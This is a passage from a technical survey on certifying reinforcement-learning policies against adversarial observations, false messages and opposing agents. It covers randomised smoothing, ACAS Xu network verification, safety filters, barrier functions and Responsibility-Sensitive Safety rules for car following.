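Randomised smoothing works with any network, because it never looks inside. The agent adds random bell-curve (Gaussian) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its observation many times over and takes the action its network chooses most often. Suppose the network picks the most common action with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019, for image classifiers, that no error smaller than

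$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

changes the winner, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a 90–10 split, $R$ is 0.128.

The proof works because the error an attacker adds only shifts the cloud of noisy observations. The shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the original, so the probability of any action can change only by a limited amount. More noise increases the overlap but makes the agent's choice less clear. Wu and colleagues, who average the network's ratings over the noise instead of counting choices, found that agents for the road-crossing game Freeway could tolerate noise with a $\sigma$ of 1.0. In Pong, the suitable range was only about 0.01 to 0.03. The certified radius in Pong also rose and fell periodically during play.

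The certificate applies to the noisy policy, which may not be the one deployed. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains agents to find routes without colliding, and certifies smoothed versions of their policies. With $\sigma=0.10$, smoothing cuts the agents' success rate to about 65 percent even when nobody attacks. The paper therefore recommends deploying the unsmoothed policy and treats the certificate as a "sanity check". That's reasonable, but it leaves the deployed policy without a certificate.

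### From one action to a whole episode

In a deterministic game, if the error an attacker introduces is smaller than the certified radius at every step, the policy's actions don't change and neither does its score, so the reward is certified too. This argument fails if the radius is too small at even one step.

Wu and colleagues get around the problem with a search. At each state, they work out which actions an error of size $\varepsilon$ could cause, follow every one of them, and repeat this at the states that result. The lowest score on any branch is a lower bound on the score for the whole episode. An attacker who adapts during play can't push the score below this bound, because the search already includes every action the attacker could cause. However, the number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of steps at which an error could change the action. Ten such steps with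 two possible actions each give 1,024 branches. The method also requires a deterministic environment.

Kumar and colleagues avoid the search by treating the whole episode as one random event. Their agent adds fresh noise to each observation and acts on it once. Let $p$ be the probability that this noisy agent wins when nobody interferes, and let $B$ be the attacker's total budget, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Then

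$$\Pr(\text{win under attack})\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

An agent that normally wins 99 percent of its games wins at least 91 percent if $B=\sigma$, 63 percent if $B=2\sigma$ and 25 percent if $B=3\sigma$. For games with a numerical score, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the chance of exceeding each possible score and add up the results. They estimate $p$ from 10,000 episodes, and the floor holds with 95 percent confidence.

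This formula also shows why long episodes are hard to certify. An attacker that may add an error of up to $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps has a total budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$. If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, the 99 percent agent's floor falls to 91 percent after 100 steps, 63 percent after 400 and 25 percent after 900. Kumar and colleagues certified a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, and reported that their certificates don't scale to the full game.

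### When the attacker adapts between steps

The proof for image classifiers doesn't carry over to episodes unchanged. It compares two round clouds of noise, one with the attacker's error and one without. Over two steps, the agent's noise also forms a round cloud, with one direction for each step. If the attacker fixes both errors in advance, the cloud shifts but stays round. But the attacker could instead watch the first step and add an error in the second only if the noise in the first pushed the agent to the right. Then only half of the cloud shifts, so it is no longer round and the proof doesn't apply.

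Kumar and colleagues extend the guarantee to attackers that adapt, in two steps. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by randomising, since at least one outcome of its random choices must be as damaging as the average. They then consider all games and policies in which the agent wins with probability $p$ when not attacked, and show that an attacker can do the greatest possible damage by using its whole perturbation budget on the first number in the first observation. This attacker never adapts, so the noise in the observations again spreads equally in every direction, and the simple formula holds for every attacker.

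In real Pong, an attacker would do better to wait until the ball is near the paddle. The first-step attack is the worst case only in a game built so that the agent's result depends entirely on that one number. Since such a game exists, nobody can improve the formula without using more information about the specific game. In most games, even the best attack probably does less damage than the formula allows.

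Li and colleagues rely on the same result in their 2026 certificate for risk-adjusted reward, which covers errors only in the first observation. They found that training an agent to avoid risk usually raised its certified floor, up to a point. In a task where an agent decides when to repair a machine that is wearing out, they suggest that cautious agents repair it earlier, so a false reading is less likely to change the decision. Extremely cautious agents repair it far too early and earn less. Li and colleagues didn't attack any of these policies, so a policy with a higher floor might be more robust or merely easier to certify.

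### How close do certificates come to real attacks?

In Pong and in a pole-balancing task, the certified minimum score for Kumar and colleagues' smoothed agents was higher than the score undefended agents got under attack. Smoothing therefore provably beats having no defence on these two tasks, provided that the attacker stays within the budget. When attacked, the smoothed agents scored far above their certified minimum. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak, and they describe serious practical difficulties in attacking smoothed agents.

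Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods and attacked them with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an observation in the direction that does the most harm. Over a wide range of error sizes, the score of some Freeway agents under attack equalled the floor from the search, so that score was the true worst case. In Pong, the same search gave a floor above zero only for small errors and little noise. Some agents with the same score under attack had very different floors, so neither number is a good substitute for the other.

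*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) extended smoothing to teams whose members each receive a slightly wrong observation. The method calculates a radius for every agent and uses the smallest as the team's radius. Each radius comes from a statistical test that can be wrong, and the errors accumulate across agents and steps. A team of four acting for 100 steps needs 400 tests, so at 99 percent confidence up to four would be wrong on average.

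Mu and colleagues correct for this by limiting the expected share of false certificates. They also weight each test by how much the agent's action matters to the team, so unimportant agents pass more easily. They leave agents that fail out of the minimum. A radius "for the team" at a given state may therefore not cover every agent, and a smaller error could change the actions of those left out.

For total reward, they search possible episodes much as Wu and colleagues do, letting agents that fail the test take either of their two most common actions. The table gives some results for teams of two (Checkers) and four (Switch) trained with two standard algorithms, VDN and QMIX.

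| Game and training | Noise $\sigma$ | Certified error size | Certified reward | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, VDN | 0.1 | 0.0309 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| Checkers, QMIX | 0.1 | 0.0384 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| Switch, VDN | 0.03 | 0.0147 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Switch, VDN | 0.1 | 0.036 | 14 | 14.4 |
| Switch, QMIX | 0.1 | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

The certified floor equals the reward earned under attack in 10 of the 12 settings that Mu and colleagues tested. The largest gap was in Switch with $\sigma=0.06$, where the certified reward was 14.4 and the attacked team earned 19.4. However, the certificates cover only tiny errors, and an exact match doesn't mean that a team performs well. For the QMIX team in Switch, the floor and the attacked reward are both −20.

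### Outvoting false messages

Limiting the size of an error doesn't work well for messages. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the number of false messages. At each step, the attacker may arbitrarily rewrite up to $C$ of the messages that an agent receives, where $C$ is less than half of the total. The agent doesn't know which messages are false.

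Sun and colleagues train a policy that acts on its own observations and a small random subset of $k$ messages. After training, the agent runs this policy on every subset of that size and combines the resulting actions. It takes the action with the most votes if it is choosing from a list, or the median if the action is a number, such as a speed.

Suppose an agent receives nine messages and two are false. A subset of $k$ messages is clean if all of them are true, so $\binom{7}{k}$ of the $\binom{9}{k}$ subsets are clean.

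| Messages per subset | Subsets | Clean | With a false message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 15 |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 49 |

Taking the median works only if more than half the subsets are clean. This is true for pairs, so the median lies between the lowest and highest answers from clean subsets. With subsets of three, the attacker influences 49 of the 84 answers and can push the median anywhere.

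A vote needs a different condition, because clean subsets can split their votes even when they are the majority. Suppose 11 of the 21 clean pairs vote to go left and 10 to go right, while the attacker gets all 15 remaining pairs to vote for stopping. The agent stops, although most of its pairs were clean. Sun and colleagues therefore require the winning action to get more votes than there are subsets containing a false message, which means at least 16 of 36 for pairs and at least 50 of 84 for subsets of three. At least one clean subset must then have voted for the winner. The agent can check the vote count at every step without knowing which messages are false, if it knows how many there could be.

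Suppose an attacker controls two of nine messages, and the policy votes using every subset of a given size. With pairs, 21 subsets are clean, and if they all agree, they outvote the other 15 whatever the attacker does. With subsets of three, the 35 clean ones could all agree and still lose to the other 49. Smaller subsets are therefore safer, but each gives the policy less information. Single messages work as long as fewer than half are corrupted. Sun and colleagues use the largest subset size for which most subsets are clean.

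Their reward certificate for votes assumes that both conditions hold at every step. The agent's total reward is then at least the lowest total that the policy could have earned from random clean subsets with no attacker present. Sun and colleagues suggest estimating this lowest total from training runs. Such an estimate will usually be too high, because the worst run in a sample is rarely the worst run possible. (For numerical actions, they subtract a further amount that depends on how much the clean suggestions differ in their effects.)

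The experiments applied the method, using pairs of messages, to agents that gather food and agents that manage inventories. The strongest attacker used reinforcement learning to find the false messages that would hurt one chosen victim most. With one or two false messages, the defended agent did about as well as with none. With three, only 15 of 36 pairs in the inventory task contain no false message and the guarantee no longer applies, but the agent still beat the alternatives. Undefended agents and agents trained against an attacker sometimes did worse than agents that ignored all messages.

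### Proofs about training against an opponent

None of the certificates so far covers an adversarial policy, which attacks through its actions rather than through false information. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) does consider an attacker that acts through another agent in the same environment. The attacker controls that agent with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and otherwise the agent follows its normal policy.

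With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the victim loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is a reward certificate against every opponent policy, but a very weak one. With $\gamma=0.99$, it allows a loss of $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$, although the victim can't earn more than 100 in total. The allowed loss is below that maximum only if the attacker is in control less than once in 200 steps.

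Their main result is a training guarantee. In the $xy$ game from the section on self-play, where player 2 pays player 1 the product of their numbers, players who adjust at the same speed never reach the equilibrium. Suppose instead that both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, and that the attacker (player 2) finds its best response before each step by the victim (player 1). If the victim's $x$ is 0.5, the attacker picks $y=-1$, and the victim does better by lowering $x$. The same happens at any positive $x$, so $x$ moves steadily to 0, the only choice that no attacker can exploit.

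Liu and colleagues prove that this works in general Markov games with finitely many states, even if the attacker just takes much larger steps than the victim instead of finding a full best response. The steps in this version have to be extremely small, and halving the tolerance $\kappa$ makes the victim's 256 times smaller and the attacker's 16 times smaller.

The theorem assumes that the victim's policy is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. Neural networks don't work this way, because changing a weight alters the policy in many states at once. The theorem also needs a finite "mismatch coefficient", a measure of how much more often play reaches a state than games start there. In Go every game starts from an empty board, so the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no finite training time. As with fictitious play, the guarantee covers a random draw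 from the policies produced during training, not the last one. Liu and colleagues say that standard techniques would extend the guarantee to the final policy.

In tests on Kuhn poker, a three-card game where exploitability can be computed exactly, policies trained against a faster-learning attacker were less exploitable than those trained with both sides learning at the same speed. In simulated sumo wrestling, new attackers trained against the finished neural network policies won less often than they did against policies from self-play or fictitious play. The theorem doesn't cover those networks, so the evidence for their robustness, like that for the retrained Go programs, comes only from the attacks people have tried.

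## Does a robustness certificate make a policy safe?

A robustness certificate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy to be safe. For example, a car's policy might be to always accelerate, whatever its sensors report. No sensor error of any size can change its action, so the policy has a perfect action certificate in every state, but the car will still crash into the first obstacle in its path.

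Bounds on lost reward, like the one in the previous section, have the same problem. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proved a bound proportional to the largest change that false observations can cause in a policy's action probabilities. For the accelerating car, that change is zero and so is the loss, because false readings can't make the car do worse than it already does.

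A second car has a policy that switches between full throttle and hard braking at the slightest change in its input, so it has no useful certificate. But a safety filter checks each action and brakes instead if that action might leave the car unable to stop in time. Suppose the car approaches a parked lorry at 20 metres per second. It decides once a second, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s². One more second of acceleration would take it 21 metres forward and raise its speed to 22 metres per second, and it would then need 48.4 metres to stop. The filter therefore allows acceleration only if the lorry is at least 69.4 metres away. The filter applies the same test to every speed and action, so the car never hits the lorry, provided it starts with enough room to stop, its brakes work and its distance readings are correct.

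Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built something similar for two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Neural networks compress a large table of rules, and a smaller table overrides the networks wherever they disagree with the original. In the horizontal system, the networks match the original table at 99.65 percent of its grid points, and the smaller table corrects the rest. Less accurate networks would need a larger override table, but the combined system would still match the original at every grid point. Between grid points, the system rounds to the nearest one. Matching the original rules does not show that those rules prevent collisions.

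### What a certificate leaves open

Certificates for small observation errors don't cover an opponent that changes the true state by moving. Requiring the victim to keep the same action would then be a mistake, because a car should react when another swerves into its lane. A safety proof has to cover every position the opponent can reach and specify which actions are acceptable in each. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, which must never choose "forward" for any lidar reading within a margin of error. For that single step, proving the policy robust can be equivalent to proving it safe.

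A certificate can limit the error in each decision without limiting the error that builds up over many decisions. Suppose a certificate proves that false readings can push a car sideways by at most one centimetre per decision. At ten decisions a second, the car could be a metre out of position after ten seconds. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, add that an action that is safe now may lead to a state in which the policy is easier to attack. Ruling out both problems requires a model of how actions change the state, and a proof that covers the policy and its surroundings together for as long as the system runs. Engineers call this closed-loop verification, as opposed to open-loop verification, which examines the network alone.

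Even a certificate for a whole episode may bound the average reward when safety depends on how often the policy fails. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) illustrates its method with a system whose state is a single number, starting at 1. At each of two steps, the agent's action equals the number it observes, and the reward is the state plus the action. The next state is that same sum plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent earns 6 on average, and the certificate proves that an attacker who shifts each observation by up to 0.5 can't push the average below 4. If failure means a state below zero after the first step, it happens in 2.3 percent of episodes without an attack and in up to 6.7 percent with one. The certified minimum of 4 doesn't show how often these failures occur.

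The remedy is to certify a bound on the probability of failure. If an episode scores −1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, a lower bound on the expected score gives an upper bound on that probability. Xu and colleagues take a step toward this by training policies to limit a safety cost as well as to earn reward. But they estimate the worst-case cost with a trained network, so they do not prove a bound on it.

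Yang and colleagues also calculate their certified floor from a sample of starting states and a learned model of the environment. The floor therefore holds only with high probability, and only for the average over starting states. A rare start from which the policy always fails would hardly lower that average. A safety guarantee has to cover every permitted start. One way to prove such a guarantee is to divide the permitted starts into a finite number of regions and prove the claim for each.

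Finally, the real opponent may not stay within the limits the proof assumes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes an aircraft avoiding an intruder whose future path is unknown but whose vertical acceleration is at most 3 m/s². A limit like this is a good premise if it comes from physics, since an opponent can't choose to break it, but premises about intentions are weaker. In the same example, the aircraft looks for evidence that the intruder is following the collision-avoidance rules, first from radio calls and then from its flight path, and each source has a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. A hostile pilot could answer the radio correctly and fly normally until the other aircraft relied on the intruder to follow the rules, so an error rate measured on ordinary traffic wouldn't apply.

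### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of about 2 gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs.

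Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested ten properties of these networks. Each property names a region of inputs and a requirement on the output, and their program either finds an input that violates the requirement or proves that none exists. Some of the results were:

| Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold, so that it remains a good option | Proved for 41 of 45 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
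| Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching fast | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder close and approaching from the left | Always "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer in time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False |

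These proofs cover whole regions of intruder positions and speeds, not just small disturbances. Katz and colleagues also tested ordinary robustness, but only at five arbitrary points for one network. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in the inputs altered the advisory. At the other two, the limit was between 0.025 and 0.05.

A true statement about a network's outputs may have little to do with safety, as the property about an intruder straight ahead shows. The aircraft in that property approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second. In that time, even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft less than 30 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally without vertical separation, so if the aircraft are at the same altitude, one occurs even though the network satisfies the property.

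Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. Their properties became a standard test for verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses them, in 186 combinations of property and network. It allows 116 seconds for each combination, whereas some of the original checks took days. Verification has become much faster, but it still proves the same statements here as it did in 2017.

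### Closing the loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which leaves a finite number of inputs to check.

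The analysis runs backwards from every possible near collision. It computes where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and keeps only the positions from which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the near collision. It repeats this step until no positions remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active. If it reaches that distance, it has found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a near collision.

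Bak and Tran found such encounters within a minute, and the encounters still ended in near collisions when replayed without rounding. In one, the protected aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but far apart as network inputs.

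They did prove safety when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots). The proof took 3.7 million checks and 32 minutes. However, it applies only to the rounded system and rules out collisions only at one-second intervals. At 964 feet per second, slightly below that speed range, they found a near collision in the original system.

A hostile pilot can fly straight too, so every unsafe encounter found under these favourable assumptions remains possible against a real opponent. The proof for fast aircraft is less convincing because it doesn't cover an intruder that turns. Bak and Tran note that the system can clearly be unsafe against a faster intruder that manoeuvres adversarially.

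Random testing would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft were also closing vertically, and only about seven ended in a near collision. The protected aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those seven, so the simulations did not reveal the failure at 964 feet per second.

### Several learned agents

Marzari and colleagues list multi-agent systems among the open problems in verification. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) analyses teams in which a neural network steers each agent. For each pair of agents, the method computes a region containing every relative position from which the two would collide at the next step. If this region lies entirely inside the collision zone, only agents that have already collided can collide at the next step,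 so agents that start apart never collide. The proof allows for bounded errors in the measured positions. A team of ten has 45 pairs, and each pair took 200 to 320 seconds to analyse.

The proof also requires every agent to run the network that was analysed, so it no longer applies if an attacker takes over an agent. One could repeat the calculation while letting the hijacked agent take any action its motors allow, but the region would then grow and the proof might fail.

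Two papers from 2026 also assume that everyone cooperates. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) trains controllers together with their safety proofs. A verifier searches for states where the proof fails, and training continues on points near them until the verifier finds no more. To save time, the method splits the search into smaller queries, each about a single agent's controller. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, approximated the policies of five to seven drones with decision trees and verified the trees. The trees satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including a 1 percent limit on the probability of collision, which was 0.3 percent. The evidence that the original networks behave like the trees comes from tests, so the proofs don't cover the networks.

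Assumptions can also fail without an opponent. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones outdoors with conventional rather than learned controllers. Each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, broadcasts it and checks it against the other drones' boxes. The original code was too slow for the drones' computers, and their radios were too unreliable for central control, so the team had to redesign the method. The new version avoided all collisions, but its guarantee still depends on the messages arriving and being true, and a hostile drone could broadcast a false box.

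### When a certificate does imply safety

Let $F$ be the set of failure states, $\mathcal{B}$ the opponent's possible actions and $f(s,a,b)$ the state that follows when the agent chooses $a$ and the opponent $b$. A policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s_0$ is safe forever if there is a set of states $I$, with a list $A(s)$ of permitted actions for each state in it, such that

$$s_0\in I,\qquad I\cap F=\varnothing$$

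$$f(s,a,b)\in I\quad\text{for all } s\in I,\; a\in A(s),\; b\in\mathcal{B}$$

$$\pi(s+\delta)\in A(s)\quad\text{for all } s\in I,\; \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The agent starts in $I$. As long as it is there, it chooses a permitted action even if its observation is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, and every permitted action keeps it in $I$ whatever the opponent does. It therefore never reaches $F$. (In a physical system, the proof also has to rule out failures between decisions.)

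A robustness certificate can help establish the last line. If the policy's normal action in a state is permitted and no error of size $\varepsilon$ changes it, the condition holds in that state. It must hold in every state of $I$, not just in a few tested ones. The condition is weaker than what an action certificate guarantees, because the action may change as long as it stays on the list. The car that always accelerates fails the condition because no suitable list includes accelerating close to a wall.

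*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) makes an argument of this kind, without observation errors, for networks that tell an aircraft to climb or descend. Earlier work had supplied the set $I$ and the permitted actions, with a proof that they prevent collisions for unlimited time. That left the open-loop question of whether the networks ever choose an action that isn't permitted.

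For an intruder in level flight, the networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". Teuber and colleagues found violations after each of the other six advisories they analysed. In one case, the network issued a climb advisory and then a descend advisory, which led to a near collision six seconds later. When the intruder could climb or descend, even the two previously safe cases had violations. The proofs also don't cover the networks' "clear of conflict" advisories.

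The best case for certificates is as a premise in an argument like this, especially where a network interprets camera images. Nobody can write down a model of every image an attacker might produce, but the rest of the safety argument needs only a limit on the resulting error. The second car's filter is a simple example. Let $g(x)$ be the distance to the lorry that a network estimates from image $x$, $d$ the true distance and $\delta$ the attacker's change to the image. Then

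$$|g(x+\delta)-d|\;\le\;|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|+|g(x)-d|$$

A certificate limits the first term on the right, say to 5 metres, for every change in the stated set, which testing could not do. It doesn't limit the second term, the network's error on an unaltered image. If other evidence indicates that this error is at most 3 metres, the total error is at most 8 metres, and the filter should allow acceleration only when the estimate is at least 77.4 metres instead of 69.4. This 8-metre margin fails if the attacker can do something outside the certified set, such as covering the back of the lorry with a picture of an empty road.

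## What safety can be guaranteed against every opponent?

The safety proof in the previous section uses a robust invariant set, which is a set of states $I$ that no opponent can force the agent to leave. Teuber and colleagues took theirs from earlier work on aircraft. One can also compute the largest such set directly by treating safety as a game against an opponent whose only aim is to make the agent fail.

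### The safety game

Let the margin $g(s)$ measure how far state $s$ is from failure, such as a car's distance to the nearest obstacle. A negative margin means that the agent has failed, so the failure set is

$$F=\{s : g(s)<0\}$$

Staying out of $F$ for now doesn't guarantee safety later. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action that breaks no rule can still lead to a state from which nothing can prevent a later failure. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, ten metres from a wall, hasn't crashed but can no longer brake in time.

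The value of the safety game, $V(s)$, is the smallest margin the agent will ever have from state $s$ onwards if both sides play as well as they can. In discrete time, it satisfies the Isaacs equation, named after Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games in the 1950s:

$$V(s)=\min\Bigl\{\,g(s),\;\max_{a}\,\min_{b\in\mathcal{B}}\,V\bigl(f(s,a,b)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

As before, $f(s,a,b)$ is the next state and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of actions available to the opponent. The term $g(s)$ is the current margin, and the other term is the smallest margin the agent can still secure from the next step onwards. The outer minimum takes the smaller of the two, so later success cannot make up for a crash, as it could if the agent were maximizing a sum of rewards.

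The order of "max" and "min" means that the agent commits to $a$ first and the opponent then picks $b$ knowing $a$. An opponent that has to move at the same time as the agent can't do more harm, so a guarantee from the equation also holds against it.

For example, suppose a robot stands on a row of five squares, numbered −2 to 2, and fails if it leaves them. Each turn, it moves up to one square, and an opponent pushes it by up to one square. The margin $g$ is 2 in the middle and 0 at either end. We solve the equation by starting with $V=g$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until $V$ stops changing.

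| Square | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin now, $g$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $V$ if the opponent sees the robot's move first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $V$ if the robot sees the push first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $V$ if pushes can be two squares | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 |

An opponent that sees the robot's move before pushing can always knock it one square off centre, but no further, because the robot steps back toward the centre each turn. A robot that sees the push before moving can cancel it and stay in the middle. On a platform with only one square, the robot would survive only if it saw the push first.

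The states where $V$ is at least zero form the largest robust invariant set. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* that outside this set, the worst disturbances force a failure whatever the agent does. When pushes can be two squares, the set is empty, so no amount of training will make the robot safe.

### Safety filters and barrier functions

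Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give a common framework for safety filters like the one that kept the car from hitting the parked lorry. If $V$ is known, the filter can be very simple:

$$a_{\text{executed}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } \min_{b\in\mathcal{B}} V(f(s,a,b))\ge 0\\ a^{*} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $a^{*}$ is the action that keeps the worst-case value highest. The policy behind the filter can be any neural network, trained in any way, because the proof concerns only what the filter lets through. A filter is perfect if it passes every action that keeps the agent in the largest robust invariant set and replaces every other action.

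This filter waits until the last moment and then intervenes abruptly. A control barrier function makes the agent slow down earlier. With $V$ as the barrier function, an action must satisfy

$$\min_{b\in\mathcal{B}} V(f(s,a,b))\;\ge\;\beta\bigl(V(s)\bigr)$$

where $\beta$ specifies how much of the value has to survive each step. If $\beta(V)=0.8V$ and the value is 10 metres, it must be at least 8 metres after one step and 6.4 after two, so the agent can approach the edge ever more slowly but never cross it. The filter executes the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), early versions in effect required that the value never shrink at all, which is stricter than safety needs.

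Engineers usually design barrier functions by hand, and these often protect only part of the largest safe set. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares several barrier functions for an inverted pendulum that fails if it leans more than 60 degrees. An opponent pushes the pendulum, and a motor of limited strength keeps it up. The hand-designed barrier function allows an upright pendulum to swing at up to about 1 radian per second. Integrating the equations of motion shows that the motor could keep it from failing at up to about 3 radians per second.

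Oh and colleagues trained a barrier function that covered nearly the whole safe set. They then tested each filter from 20 starting points near the edge of its own safe set, against the worst disturbance they could compute for that filter. No pendulum fell, even with an older barrier function whose proof doesn't hold for a motor of limited strength, so the tests couldn't distinguish a filter with a guarantee from one without.

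### How closely can one car follow another?

For two cars in a single lane, one can solve the safety game by hand. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) do so in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for self-driving cars. In the worst case, the leading car brakes as hard as it is allowed to, while the following car keeps accelerating until it responds. The smallest safe gap is

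$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if this is negative. The following car has speed $v_r$, response time $\rho$, maximum acceleration $a$ during that time and braking $b_r$ afterwards. The leading car has speed $v_f$ and brakes at up to $b_f$. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response takes 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the cars brake at 4 and 8 m/s², then

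$$d_{\min}=10+0.25+55.1-25\approx 40.4\text{ metres}$$

Whenever the gap becomes smaller than $d_{\min}$, the following car must start braking within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Because the gap was safe until then, the car can't reach the one in front while it responds and brakes. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, which proves that the following car never hits the leading one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used formal methods to verify the rules for cars driving in the same direction and in opposite directions.

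The proof holds only if the leading car brakes no harder than the assumed limit. If that limit is 8 m/s² and the car brakes at 10, it stops 5 metres sooner, and a following car that kept exactly the minimum gap hits it at about 6 m/s. A driver who wants to be hit from behind can cause this collision by braking harder than the limit.

Assuming a stronger opponent would close this loophole but reduce traffic flow. If the leading car could stop instantly, the last term in the formula would disappear and the safe gap would grow to about 65.4 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would prevent normal traffic. They want regulators to set the limits, since these determine what drivers may assume about each other.

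If other drivers may ram a car, there is often no safe gap. Two cars that meet head-on in one lane at 20 m/s need about 131 metres to avoid a collision if both brake at 4 m/s². If only one brakes, it can stop completely and still get hit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car with traffic on all sides, which cannot ensure that no neighbour hits it. Any motorway with more than two lanes leads to this situation, so a car could avoid it only by staying off such motorways.

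RSS therefore counts an accident as a car's failure only if that car caused it. The rules are a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, under which people have to take reasonable precautions but needn't prepare for everything others might do. If the gap becomes unsafe and a car doesn't respond as the rules require, that car is responsible for any crash. If every driver follows the rules, no accidents happen.

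This makes a guarantee possible, but it might not be the one passengers expected, because a hostile driver who doesn't mind being blamed can still hurt them. Responsibility can also be hard to establish. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) shows that if cars receive each other's positions with a delay, they can identify different moments as the start of the danger, and it is not obvious that every accident has such a moment.

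### Learning to play the safety game

Most robots are too complicated for a formula, and the standard numerical method computes $V$ at every point of a grid. With 100 values for each number that describes the state, a state of six numbers requires $10^{12}$ grid points, and a four-legged robot with a state of 36 numbers would require $10^{72}$. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that in practice the grid method has handled states of at most six numbers.

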